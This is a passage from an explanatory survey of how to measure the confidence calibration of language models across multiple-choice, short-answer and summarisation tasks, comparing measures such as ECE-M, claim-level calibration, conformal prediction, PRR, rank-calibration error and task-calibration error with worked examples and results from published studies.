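For "good", the gaps are 0.20 in the first group and 0.10 in the second, which average 0.15. ECE-M is $0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.45 \times 0.10 + 0.30 \times 0.15$, or about 0.10.

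ECE-M treats the levels as unrelated categories, so it penalises confidence that a good summary is "fair" as much as confidence that it is "poor". Huang and colleagues therefore add a second measure that depends on the distance between levels. They compute the average quality that each confidence distribution implies (0.80 for the first ten summaries and 0.45 for the second ten) and correlate it with the actual quality (on average 0.70 and 0.35). Lowering every implied score by 0.3 wouldn't change the correlation, so it is closer to a measure of discrimination than of calibration.

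Their third measure, *selective F1*, uses two thresholds. The quality threshold defines an acceptable answer, and the confidence threshold is the share of the model's confidence that must lie at or above that quality for the system to show the answer. If only "good" summaries are acceptable and the confidence threshold is 0.5, the system shows the first ten summaries. Five of these are good, so precision is 0.50. There are six good summaries in total, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83. The F1 score is 0.63, compared with 0.46 for showing all 20.

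The model still has to supply these distributions, and Huang and colleagues get them in two ways:

- *Repeated self-evaluation.* The model grades its own answer from 0 to 5, ten times. If it gives seven 4s and three 3s, its confidence is 0.7 in a quality of 0.8 and 0.3 in a quality of 0.6.
- *Pairwise consistency.* The model answers ten times, and the first answer is the one that counts. Another program measures how similar it is to each of the other nine. If three of the nine have a similarity of 0.8, the confidence in a quality of 0.8 is 3/9.

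Pairwise consistency assumes that an answer which is 80% similar to the model's other answers is probably about 80% right. Two of the paper's examples show how this can fail. A model asked for the municipalities in a Philippine province listed ten correct ones and got full marks, because the grading rule requires only five for full recall. Its other answers listed partly different municipalities, so its implied quality was only 0.51. A model asked for notable mailing-list software gave nearly the same list of products every time. Its implied quality was 0.98, but none of the products were in the reference answer.

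### Why pairwise consistency fails on summaries

Huang and colleagues tested five models, ranging from Llama 2 13B to GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 500 questions from each of three long-answer datasets and on 100 news articles from CNN/DailyMail. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, QAMPARI asks for lists, and ELI5 asks for explanations that a five-year-old could follow. GPT-4 graded everything except the lists. The table shows averages over the five models, in per cent:

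| | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 | CNN/DailyMail summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE-M, self-evaluation | 29.0 | 42.8 | 31.2 | 15.2 |
| ECE-M, pairwise consistency | 18.3 | 26.2 | 24.9 | 64.5 |
| Correlation, self-evaluation | 16.3 | 21.9 | 26.9 | 19.2 |
| Correlation, pairwise consistency | 46.8 | 39.1 | 24.9 | 15.5 |

Pairwise consistency has the lower ECE-M on all three sets of questions, but on summaries its ECE-M is more than four times that of self-evaluation. Huang and colleagues suggest that agreement is easier to measure when answers consist of facts and more ambiguous when the task is open-ended. This explanation fits the correlations fairly well, since pairwise consistency no longer has the higher correlation on ELI5 or the summaries. It doesn't explain the jump in ECE-M, because ELI5 is also open-ended and pairwise consistency still has the lower ECE-M there.

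Most of the jump probably comes from a mismatch of scales. GPT-4 graded each summary only once, because the grades clustered around 0.8 with little variation. A simple baseline in the study, which put nearly all its confidence on the lowest quality level, shows roughly how strongly they clustered. Its ECE-M on summaries was 77.2%, about what it would get if 87% of the summaries had the same grade and the rest shared another. A confidence score therefore does well on ECE-M only if it puts most of its weight on 0.8.

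Self-evaluation uses the same 0-to-5 scale as the grader, and a model that rates its summaries as decent will often give them a 4, which becomes 0.8. Pairwise consistency instead measures the share of a summary's sentences whose content also appears in another summary. This share is lower when two good summaries select different facts, even though neither is worse for it. For a three-sentence summary, the share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, none of which rounds to 0.8 on a six-level scale. This rounding problem did not arise on ELI5, where a language model rated the similarity of the two whole answers from 0 to 5.

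The low ECE-M of self-evaluation also doesn't show that the model can tell a good summary from a bad one. If 87% of the summaries have a grade of 0.8, a model that gave itself 4 out of 5 every time would have an ECE-M of about 13%, slightly better than the measured 15.2%. The correlations for the two methods, 19.2% and 15.5%, are both weak, and 100 articles are too few to tell them apart. The reversal is therefore good evidence that the two methods produce numbers on different scales, but not that models are better at judging their own summaries than their own factual answers.

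Selective F1 has the same weakness. If 87% of summaries pass a quality threshold of 0.8, showing all of them would score about 93%. Self-evaluation scored 92.0%. Llama 2 70B reached 93.6% even though the correlation between its confidence and the quality of its summaries was only 6.4%.

A model can also score well on selective F1 by being good at the task. On ASQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest selective F1 of the five models (76.7%) but also the highest ECE-M and the lowest correlation. It wrote the best answers, so even a poorly chosen subset of them contained many good ones. Huang and colleagues recognise this and recommend reporting all three measures together.

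The distributions were useful on factual questions. In a cascade on ASQA and QAMPARI, Llama 2 13B answered first and passed low-confidence questions to GPT-4. Pairwise consistency was generally the best measure for selecting which questions to pass on, while a baseline that used only the average word overlap between answers did about as well as random selection. Fine-tuning Llama 2 13B on ASQA's reference answers also raised the correlation for pairwise consistency from 48.0% to 58.9%. Neither experiment included summaries.

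### Confidence as a forecast of average quality

A simpler solution keeps one number but changes what it predicts. If $Q$ is the quality of an output, between 0 and 1, and $C$ is the confidence, the model is calibrated when

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid C = q] = q.$$

If a model is calibrated, summaries with a confidence of 0.7 should have an average quality of 0.7. When every output is either right or wrong, average quality is the share that are right, so this becomes the ordinary definition of calibration. The only change to ECE is that it compares average confidence with average quality, rather than accuracy, in each bin.

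This removes the need for a cut-off. In the earlier example of five summaries with quality scores from 0.5 to 0.9, a confidence of 0.7 looked too high or too low depending on the cut-off. The summaries' average quality is 0.7, so the error is now zero.

However, a forecast of expected quality is the same for both readings of "70% confident". A summary that is certainly 70% right has an expected quality of 0.7, and so does one with a 70% chance of being perfect and a 30% chance of being worthless. Huang and colleagues' distributions distinguish the two cases, which would presumably matter to a newspaper that plans to publish without checking.

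With graded quality, the Brier score becomes an ordinary mean squared error, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C - Q)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(C - \mathbb{E}[Q \mid C])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Q \mid C)\big].$$

The first part of the squared error is the calibration error. The second is the variation in quality among outputs with the same confidence, which relabelling the confidence scores cannot remove. For the five summaries, the calibration error is zero and the variation is 0.02. If quality hardly varies, as with the CNN/DailyMail grades, a constant forecast gets a very low squared error.

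Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, use this idea to turn any raw score, such as a sequence probability or an entropy, into a forecast of quality. They call the result *performance-calibrated confidence*, and it comes in two versions. Both start from a set of outputs with known quality:

- The *binned* version sorts the outputs by raw score and divides them into groups. A new output's confidence is the average quality of the group it falls into.
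- The *isotonic* version fits a curve from raw score to quality that never reverses the order of the outputs. If a stretch of the data goes the wrong way, the method averages over that stretch.

The binned version can change the order of the outputs, since a group with better raw scores may have lower average quality. The isotonic version can't reverse the order, so it largely preserves the raw score's discrimination. For almost every raw score, both versions had a lower squared error than methods that only rescaled the scores to fit between 0 and 1. This was expected, because those methods don't take quality into account.

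They pooled multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics problems, translations and one-sentence summaries, and fitted a single function to convert raw scores into confidences for all of them. Pooling can hide large errors. Suppose that answers with a raw score of 0.6 have an average quality of 0.9 on multiple-choice questions and 0.5 on summaries, with equal numbers of each. The pooled function turns 0.6 into 0.7, which is right on average but 20 points too low for the multiple-choice questions and 20 points too high for the summaries. A low pooled error therefore doesn't show that a confidence of 0.7 corresponds to the same average quality on each task.

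Fitting separate functions to different kinds of text should help, and Liu and colleagues do this in their 2026 method for summaries, *group isotonic regression binning*. It works in three steps:

1. A language model converts the article and summary into an embedding, from which a simple linear model predicts six quality scores: completeness, conciseness, faithfulness, consistency, fluency and coherence.
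2. A clustering algorithm groups article-summary pairs with similar embeddings.
3. Within each group, isotonic regression adjusts the predicted scores to match the actual ones.

The "actual" scores come from two automatic metrics that use language models, so a calibrated forecast of 0.85 for completeness means the metric's average score will be 0.85. The forecast comes from an outside predictor and isn't the confidence of the model that wrote the summary.

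The method had the lowest ECE, or tied for it, on all six qualities, but the average improvement was small. One minus the ECE rose by 2.7%, compared with 2.2% for an earlier method that also groups similar texts. Calibration also did little to help tell good summaries from bad ones. In judging whether a summary was better than the average one for its article, the new method did best on three qualities and the unadjusted predictions did best on the other three.

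Liu and colleagues also adjusted the faithfulness scores of a language-model grader to match human ratings:

| | ECE | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.017 | 0.052 |
| Earlier grouping method | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| Group isotonic regression binning | 0.007 | 0.060 |

The paper describes the calibrated scores as better on every measure, but the squared error of its own method got worse. Since the calibration error fell, the adjusted scores were probably less informative about individual summaries. The expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.017 before any adjustment, so there was very little to correct.

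The same method worked on question answering, where the raw scores were the confidence that models stated in their own answers. On MMLU, it had the lowest Brier score in all four combinations of model and prompt, although *Platt scaling*, which fits a single S-shaped curve to the scores, had the lowest ECE in all four. The method therefore transfers between tasks, but the two experiments don't compare one model's confidence in its answers with its confidence in its summaries.

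### One confidence score per claim

The third solution avoids partial correctness by splitting the summary into claims that are each right or wrong, so the ordinary ECE, Brier score and AUROC apply again. The summary of the climbing article might be split into the claims that Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit of Everest, that they did so in 1952, and that earlier expeditions had failed. A separate confidence for each claim can also show a reader that the year needs checking, which a confidence of 0.7 in the whole summary wouldn't.

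*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tests this approach with seven open models, which wrote biographies and other long factual answers. GPT-4o split each response into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. On 30 samples that the researchers checked by hand, it made errors in splitting or checking 6.4% of the time. Some of the results for Llama 3 8B on biographies are:

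| Confidence in a claim | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 20 other responses that support the claim | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| The same, leaving out responses that don't mention it | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| P(True) for the claim on its own | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Stated rating from 0 to 10 | 0.27 | 0.71 |

Vashurin and colleagues argue that sampling can't provide confidence for single claims, because other responses may not mention the claim. In biographies, though, omission seems to be informative. If a model invents an award for somebody, most of its other responses won't mention the award, and few will explicitly deny it. Excluding the responses that don't mention the award then makes it look well supported.

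Summaries may well behave differently. A summary has limited space, so other summaries will often omit a claim that the article fully supports. If only three of ten mention that earlier expeditions failed, and none contradicts it, the first method gives the claim a confidence of 0.3 and the second gives it 1.0, which is closer to the truth. This is a guess, because none of the study's three datasets involves summarising a given text, but it is a good reason not to apply the 0.10 to summaries.

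Judging summaries claim by claim also requires a different correctness label. A fact-checker that searches the web tests whether a claim is true, while faithfulness depends on whether the article supports it. If the article wrongly dates the ascent to 1952, a summary that repeats that date is faithful even though the date is false.

The study's main finding is that models that look well calibrated on whole responses look worse on individual claims. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, using support from other responses as the confidence measure gave an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.18 on claims. Averaging confidence and correctness over each response lowered these to 0.06 and 0.03.

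Much of this difference comes from averaging. Suppose a response has five claims, each with a confidence of 0.8, and four of them are right. The Brier score for the claims is 0.16. For the whole response, average confidence and average correctness are both 0.8, so the squared error is zero. The model is perfectly calibrated in both cases. Averaging can also lower ECE, because overconfidence in one claim cancels underconfidence in another. Claim-level and response-level scores are on different scales, so a higher score for claims doesn't prove that the model has a particular problem with them.

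Claim-level confidence can also be recalibrated like any other score, as Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*. Their results for GPT-4o show how uneven the benefits are:

| | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling of the answer's probability | 0.096 | 0.765 | 0.118 |
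| Claim-level confidence | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.412 |

On ordinary trivia, claim-level confidence was almost perfectly calibrated but worse at separating right from wrong. It was badly calibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Abbasli and colleagues explain that GPT-4o stated the misconceptions fluently and confidently, and that splitting a confident error into smaller pieces doesn't lower the model's confidence in any of them.

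### The facts that a summary leaves out

Claim-level calibration covers only the claims a summary makes. If the only claim in a summary of the climbing article is that Everest is a mountain, and the model gives it a confidence of 0.99, the summary's calibration is excellent. The facts it leaves out have no confidence score or correctness label, so they can't affect the result. The usual calculation also gives every claim equal weight, whether it concerns the first ascent or the colour of a tent, so a summary with 20 claims counts four times as much as one with five.

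This matters more when training or filtering uses the scores. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to list its claims with a confidence for each, then write an answer using only the claims above a threshold. In the last stage of training, a correct claim earned 0.4 points and a wrong one lost 0.6, so a claim was worth making only if it had at least a 60% chance of being right. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but claim-level ECE got worse, rising from 0.124 to 0.189. It improved on two other sets of long answers.

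A model can raise its share of correct claims by saying less, so Liu and Wang also measured recall on a benchmark that lists the claims a good answer should contain. They report that recall stayed competitive with the original model's. For a summary, a list of the article's key facts would similarly show how much was left out. Measuring calibration would also require the model to give a probability that its summary covers each fact, and none of these claim-level studies collected these probabilities. The completeness forecasts of Liu and colleagues are the closest to this, but they give one score for the whole summary, so they can't show which fact is missing.

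## Which measures can be applied to all three kinds of task?

Researchers who test a model on several kinds of task often use a different calibration measure for each. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, developed a training method that makes overconfident models spread their probability over more answers. For multiple-choice questions, they report the ordinary ECE of the letter probabilities. For open-ended questions, which have no fixed list of options, they switch to Sem-ECE, where the confidence is the share of sampled responses that agree. Before the extra training, their four models had these errors:

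| | ECE, multiple-choice questions | Sem-ECE, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 0.178 | 0.051 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.142 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.074 |

Three of the four models seem better calibrated on the open-ended questions, and Mistral's error is less than a quarter as large there. But the columns use different confidence scores and different questions, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the gap comes from the scores, the questions or the format.

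Jin and colleagues compare training methods within each column, which is legitimate, but don't compare the columns with each other. Their method lowered Mistral's ECE to 0.082 and its Sem-ECE to 0.037. Comparing the columns would require a measure that works the same way for multiple-choice letters, short answers and summaries.

### Labelling every output right or wrong

The simplest option is to label every output 0 or 1 and compute the ordinary ECE or Brier score. Multiple-choice answers already have such labels, answer matching provides them for short answers, and a pass mark provides them for summaries. This keeps the usual meaning of calibration.

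The drawback of a pass mark is that a summary just below it counts the same as a hopeless one. Moving the mark also changes the results, for discrimination as well as calibration. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, graded GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers with ROUGE-L and tried a range of pass marks. Sequence probability had a lower AUROC than the other confidence scores when the pass mark was below 0.2, but the highest when it was above 0.8.

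They also found that the cut-off matters more on some tasks than on others. Most TriviaQA answers had a ROUGE-L score near 0 or 1, so a moderate change in the cut-off relabels few of them. On Meadow, a more open-ended dataset, many more scores lay in between. Summaries probably resemble Meadow in this respect, which would make labels least stable for summarisation, where they are already hardest to obtain.

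The Brier score has a further problem, because it depends on how many outputs pass. If a share $a$ of the outputs pass and the model gives every one of them a confidence of exactly $a$, its Brier score is $a(1-a)$. That is 0.09 when 90% pass and 0.25 when 50% pass. A Brier score of 0.15 is therefore worse than this uninformative constant on the easier task, and much better than it on the harder one. The *Brier skill score* corrects for this:

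$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{BS}}{a(1-a)}.$$

It is −0.67 on the easier task and 0.40 on the harder one. This removes the most obvious effect of difficulty, but not the effects of grading errors or a lenient pass mark. ECE can't be corrected in the same way, because the constant has an ECE of zero on both tasks.

### Turning every task into multiple choice

A more drastic solution is to change the tasks instead of the measure. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned five tasks into multiple-choice questions: exam questions, reading comprehension, predicting how an event continues, choosing a reply in a dialogue, and document summarisation. Each task had 10,000 questions. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. Confidence came from the probabilities the model assigned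 to the option letters.

For summarisation, the model read a news article and picked a summary. The source dataset has two summaries per article, one sound and one with invented content. Ye and colleagues added two more options drawn at random from other questions.

Their main measure is the size of a *prediction set*, which contains the options that the model can't rule out at a chosen error rate. They build the sets with *conformal prediction*, which works as follows for an error rate of 10%:

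1. Take some questions with known answers. For each one, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
2. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new question, compute the same score for every option, as if that option were correct.
4. Keep the options whose scores don't exceed the threshold.

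With 19 labelled questions, the threshold is the 18th-lowest score. If that score is 0.88, the set for a new question contains every option with a probability of at least 0.12. In the Everest example, where the normalised probabilities were 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15, the set contains 1953 and 1963.

If the new questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the sets contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time on average. This guarantee holds however badly calibrated the probabilities are. An overconfident model often gives the correct option a tiny probability, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. All 11 models in the main comparison had an average coverage between 90.2% and 92.9%, so the differences between them appear in the size of the sets:

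| | Exam questions: accuracy | Exam questions: set size | Summaries: accuracy | Summaries: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 64.3% | 2.80 | 49.3% | 2.37 |
| Yi-6B | 57.6% | 3.20 | 66.1% | 1.96 |
| Gemma-7B | 62.2% | 2.72 | 40.8% | 3.11 |
| InternLM-7B | 48.4% | 3.49 | 34.4% | 4.47 |
| Falcon-7B | 23.8% | 3.90 | 24.7% | 3.92 |

Qwen-14B's smaller sets make it look more certain about summaries than about exam questions, even though it is right less often on summaries. The smaller sets probably reflect easy wrong options rather than better judgement of summaries. A model that can rule out the summaries of other articles, but can't distinguish the sound summary from the one with invented content, would be right half the time and would need about two options in its set. Qwen-14B's accuracy is close to 50%, and its average set size fell to 2.04 when Ye and colleagues removed the two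 options that are never correct.

Set size also isn't a measure of calibration. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues varied the temperature of InternLM-7B's letter probabilities from 0.2 to 10, which takes a model from extreme confidence to near-uniform guessing. The set size stayed fairly stable because the threshold adjusts to the model's probabilities. Set size instead reflects how well the probabilities separate the correct option from the others. On exam questions, InternLM-7B was right 80% of the time when its set had one option and 13% when the set had all six.

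The result also depends on the scoring rule. Ye and colleagues tried a second rule that adds up the probabilities of all the options at least as likely as the one being scored, which gives scores of 0.70 for 1953 and 0.85 for 1963 in the Everest example. On the event-prediction task, Qwen-14B had an average set size of 1.01 with the original rule, the smallest of the 11 models. With the second rule, its average was 3.03 and it ranked sixth. Their main results average the two rules, which hides how much their results differ.

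A shared threshold for all five tasks doesn't solve the comparison problem either. When Ye and colleagues pooled the labelled questions, overall coverage stayed above 90%, and Qwen-14B's average set grew from 2.17 to 2.39 options. But the guarantee then applies only to the tasks combined, so coverage could be well above 90% on reading comprehension and well below it on summaries.

A clear advantage of the common format is that ordinary ECE applies to every task. With the largest letter probability as the confidence score, InternLM-7B had an ECE of 0.158 on exam questions, 0.096 on summaries and 0.014 on reading comprehension. The model, the confidence score and the number of options are the same throughout, so these figures are closer to a fair comparison than the two columns from Jin and colleagues, although the tasks still differ in difficulty.

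The more serious objection is that choosing a summary is a different task from writing one. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their format mainly tests understanding rather than generation. When a model picks an option, its confidence concerns text and errors that somebody else wrote. It might find the errors in its own summary harder to notice, because it has already failed to avoid them. Even on mathematics problems with a single answer, Chandak and colleagues found only weak agreement between picking the right option and producing the answer unaided. Good calibration on the converted task therefore doesn't show how far a user can trust a summary that the model writes.

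Ye and colleagues also tried conformal prediction on free text by sampling 20 answers to each TriviaQA question and treating those as the options. Coverage fell short of the 90% target for all seven models, ranging from 88.9% for Qwen-72B to 76.5% for Falcon-7B. The guarantee fails because the 20 answers may not include a correct one, and then even a set of all 20 doesn't contain a correct answer. They graded the answers by exact match, which rejects many correct answers, so the grading may account for part of the shortfall.

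### Dropping the least confident outputs

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) can be used without changing the tasks, setting a pass mark for outputs or expressing confidence as a probability. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library and benchmark for confidence scores, applies it to translation, summarisation and question answering. The calculation removes the least confident outputs one after another and tracks the average quality of those that remain. It then compares the resulting curve with one for removing outputs at random and one for an "oracle" that always removes the worst remaining output.

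$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the confidence curve and the random curve}}{\text{area between the oracle curve and the random curve}}.$$

Suppose a model writes five summaries, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their quality scores, in the same order, are 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5.

| Summaries kept | Average quality, dropping the least confident | Average quality, dropping the worst | Average quality, dropping at random |
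|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.850 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.600 |

With so few summaries, sums can replace the areas. The improvements over random dropping add up to 0.642 for the confidence scores and 0.817 for the oracle, so the PRR is 0.642/0.817, or 0.79. The same calculation works for exam questions and short answers, where every quality score is 0 or 1.

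Since PRR depends only on the order of the confidence scores, it can't detect miscalibration. If the model had stated confidences between 0.01 and 0.05 in the same order, the PRR would still be 0.79, even though a reader would conclude that all five summaries were worthless. PRR can also be computed from scores that aren't probabilities, such as semantic entropy with the sign reversed.

PRR also doesn't measure how much average quality rises when the least confident summaries are dropped. Suppose the quality scores were 0.83, 0.80, 0.82, 0.76 and 0.79, the same pattern as before with a tenth of the spread. The PRR is still 0.79, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. But dropping the two least confident summaries raises the average quality only from 0.80 to 0.82, whereas before it rose from 0.60 to 0.77. GPT-4's grades for news summaries were similarly clustered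 in the study by Huang, Liu and colleagues. A confidence score could therefore have the same PRR on short answers and summaries while being far less useful on the summaries.

### Testing whether quality rises with confidence

Huang, Li and colleagues propose a weaker form of calibration that also avoids cut-offs. A confidence score is *rank-calibrated* if outputs with higher confidence have higher quality on average. Ordinary calibration requires outputs with a confidence of 0.7 to have an average quality of 0.7, whereas rank-calibration only requires their average quality to be higher than that of outputs with a confidence of 0.6.

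To measure departures from this, they compare two rankings. Write $m(c)$ for the average quality of outputs with confidence $c$. If $C$ is the confidence of one randomly chosen output and $C'$ that of another, the *rank-calibration error* (RCE) is

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_{C}\,\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_{C'}\bigl(m(C') \ge m(C)\bigr) - \Pr\nolimits_{C'}\bigl(C' \ge C\bigr)\bigr|.$$

An output whose confidence is in the top 10% should belong to a group whose average quality is also in the top 10%. The RCE is the average gap between an output's confidence percentile and its group's quality percentile. Because $m(c)$ is unknown in practice, Huang, Li and colleagues sort the outputs by confidence into groups of equal size and rank the groups.

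Suppose that each of the five summaries in the previous example now represents a group of 100, with the same average quality:

| Group, from most to least confident | Average quality | Share of other groups with higher confidence | Share of other groups with higher quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
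| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The average gap, and therefore the RCE, is 0.20. The calculation uses the quality scores directly, so it needs no threshold for a "correct" summary. The confidence scores are used only to sort the groups, so they can have any range. The calculation can therefore use semantic entropy, which exceeded 100 for some of the GPT-3.5 answers, as easily as a percentage.

RCE is only loosely related to calibration. For right-or-wrong answers, Huang, Li and colleagues prove that a confidence score with an RCE of zero can be perfectly calibrated by changing its values without changing their order. But for any two numbers above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence score has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE. For example, if a model's confidence varies at random between 0.59 and 0.61 and 60% of its answers are right at every confidence level, the ECE is about 0.005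 but the RCE is 0.5.

(On a finite test, an uninformative score wouldn't reach 0.5. Chance would put the groups in some random order of quality, and the average gap between two random rankings of many groups is about one third.)

A low RCE doesn't show that confidence is good at identifying poor outputs either. If average quality rises from 0.596 in the least confident tenth of the outputs to 0.605 in the most confident tenth, without falling in between, the RCE is zero. Yet almost all the variation in quality would be within the groups, and the PRR could be close to zero. With differences this small, a test would need a very large number of outputs to put the groups in the right order. A task on which quality barely varies can therefore produce a high RCE from noise alone.

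The results for semantic entropy show how little the avoidance of cut-offs does for comparisons between tasks. Huang, Li and colleagues measured its RCE for GPT-3.5 with several quality metrics, including METEOR, which matches words but also gives credit for synonyms, and a metric that compares embeddings:

| RCE of semantic entropy | TriviaQA | Meadow |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.059 | 0.113 |
| METEOR | 0.209 | 0.132 |
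| Embedding similarity | 0.052 | 0.177 |

RCE can be applied to both TriviaQA and the more open-ended dataset without adjustment, but whether semantic entropy does better on TriviaQA depends on how the outputs are graded. Its RCE is better on TriviaQA than on the other dataset when outputs are graded with ROUGE-L or embedding similarity, but worse when they are graded with METEOR. The study tested RCE on four datasets, none of them multiple choice.

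Recalibration can lower rank-calibration error (RCE) only if it changes the order of the scores. Platt scaling doesn't help because it keeps them in the same order. A binning method similar to the one from Vashurin and colleagues cut the RCE of semantic entropy on TriviaQA from 0.209 to 0.047 when METEOR was used to score the answers' correctness.

### Measuring the cost of poor calibration

Someone who uses a confidence score to make decisions may care more about how much a calibration error worsens those decisions than about the size of the error. In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) define the *task-calibration error* (TCE) as the extra loss from acting on the model's own probabilities instead of calibrated ones.

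The calculation requires a *loss function*, which assigns a cost to each combination of decision and outcome. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 4 and abstaining costs 1. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least 75%. A model has two equally large groups of questions:

| Confidence | Actual share right | Decision based on the confidence | Best decision | Calibration gap | Extra loss |
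|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer | Abstain | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | Answer | Answer | 0.19 | 0 |

For the questions with a confidence of 0.90, answering gives an average loss of $0.40 \times 4 = 1.6$, while abstaining would give a loss of 1. The other group also has a large calibration gap, but that gap does not affect the decision. The TCE is 0.30 and the ECE is 0.245. A different loss function would change the TCE but not the ECE.

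More generally, let $q$ be the model's distribution over possible outcomes, and let $r(q)$ be the actual distribution of outcomes when the model predicts $q$. If $L(d, p)$ is the expected loss of decision $d$ when outcomes follow the distribution $p$, and $d^*(p)$ is the decision that minimises it, then

$$\mathrm{TCE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(d^*(q), r(q)\bigr) - L\bigl(d^*(r(q)), r(q)\bigr)\bigr].$$

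Tomov and colleagues tested this on four open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. They sampled 20 responses per prompt, converted each response to one of a fixed set of outcomes, and used the shares as $q$. They then fitted a recalibration function on labelled examples and checked whether decisions improved on other examples. The results for Qwen3-30B were:

| Task | How they measured success | Before recalibration | After | TCE before |
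|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the correctness of a response (HelpSteer) | Distance from the true rating (lower is better) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.117 |
| Rating the similarity of two sentences (STSB) | Distance from the true rating (lower is better) | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.589 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Accuracy | 78.5% | 88.3% | 0.083 |
| Calling a tool, asking for information or abstaining (When2Call) | Accuracy | 74.6% | 78.6% | 0.035 |
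| Answering or abstaining (SimpleQA Verified) | Score that penalises wrong answers (higher is better) | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.087 |
| Answering or abstaining (TriviaQA) | Score that penalises wrong answers (higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.009 |
| Listing several answers (MAQA) | Wrong inclusions and omissions (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.052 |

The TCE on MMLU means that miscalibration lowers the model's accuracy by about 8.3 percentage points. The actual gain of almost ten points is surprisingly large for a function that has no access to the questions. The function can only exploit patterns in how the errors are distributed across the answer letters, so the improvement might not carry over to a test with the options in a different order.

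Recalibration can also reduce the points a model loses to errors without making it more useful. On SimpleQA Verified, the other three models did best by abstaining on every question, which raised their scores from between −0.18 and −0.20 to zero. Their TCE also fell to zero, although they still couldn't tell which answers were right.

Across the four models and four of the datasets, TCE predicted the improvement from recalibration well, while ECE was mostly unrelated to it. TCE's success is partly a matter of definition, since TCE is the improvement that perfect recalibration would bring. ECE's failure is more informative because it confirms that a large calibration gap can be harmless and a small one harmful, depending on where the decision threshold lies.

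Estimates of TCE are not very stable. Tomov and colleagues calculated it first by dividing the possible distributions into bins and then with a smoothing method. For Qwen3-30B, smoothing raised the estimate from 0.083 to 0.148 on MMLU and from 0.052 to 0.836 on MAQA. The 0.836 exceeds the model's total loss of 0.54 on MAQA, so it can't be a sound estimate of the *extra* loss. Tomov and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to regions with very few examples.

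TCE is hard to apply to summaries mainly because it needs the same fixed list of outcomes for every item. Ratings and answer letters provide such a list, but summaries don't. On MAQA, where each question has its own list of possible answers, Tomov and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each candidate answer as a separate yes-or-no decision. A similar approach might work for the facts in an article, if somebody first listed them. Alternatively, the decision could be whether to publish a summary or send it to an editor, but that would also require a definition of an acceptable summary. None of the experiments by Tomov and colleagues involved writing summaries.

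TCE values for different tasks are also in different units, so an error of 0.117 rating points on HelpSteer cannot be compared directly with one of 8.3 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU. In principle, both could be converted to a common unit, such as the minutes of work that each mistake causes. TCE would then be the most meaningful of these measures for comparing tasks, but only for users who agree on how many wrong exam answers are as bad as one false sentence in a summary.

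### Comparable formulas and comparable values

A measure that can be computed on all three kinds of task may still give values that aren't comparable between them. Suppose a model has an ECE of 0.10 on exam questions, short answers and summaries, all labelled right or wrong. These equal values wouldn't show that the model is equally well calibrated on each task, because the lower limit on its confidence affects the exam figure, the grader's errors affect the short-answer figure, and the choice of pass mark affects the summary figure.

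The table also includes AUROC and the version of ECE that compares confidence with average quality, because both work for all three kinds of task.

| Measure | What it tests | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| ECE with right-or-wrong labels | Calibration | A confidence between 0 and 1, and a pass mark for summaries |
| Brier score with right-or-wrong labels | Calibration and discrimination together | The same, plus an adjustment for the pass rate |
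| ECE with average quality | Calibration | A confidence that forecasts quality, and a quality metric on the same 0-to-1 scale |
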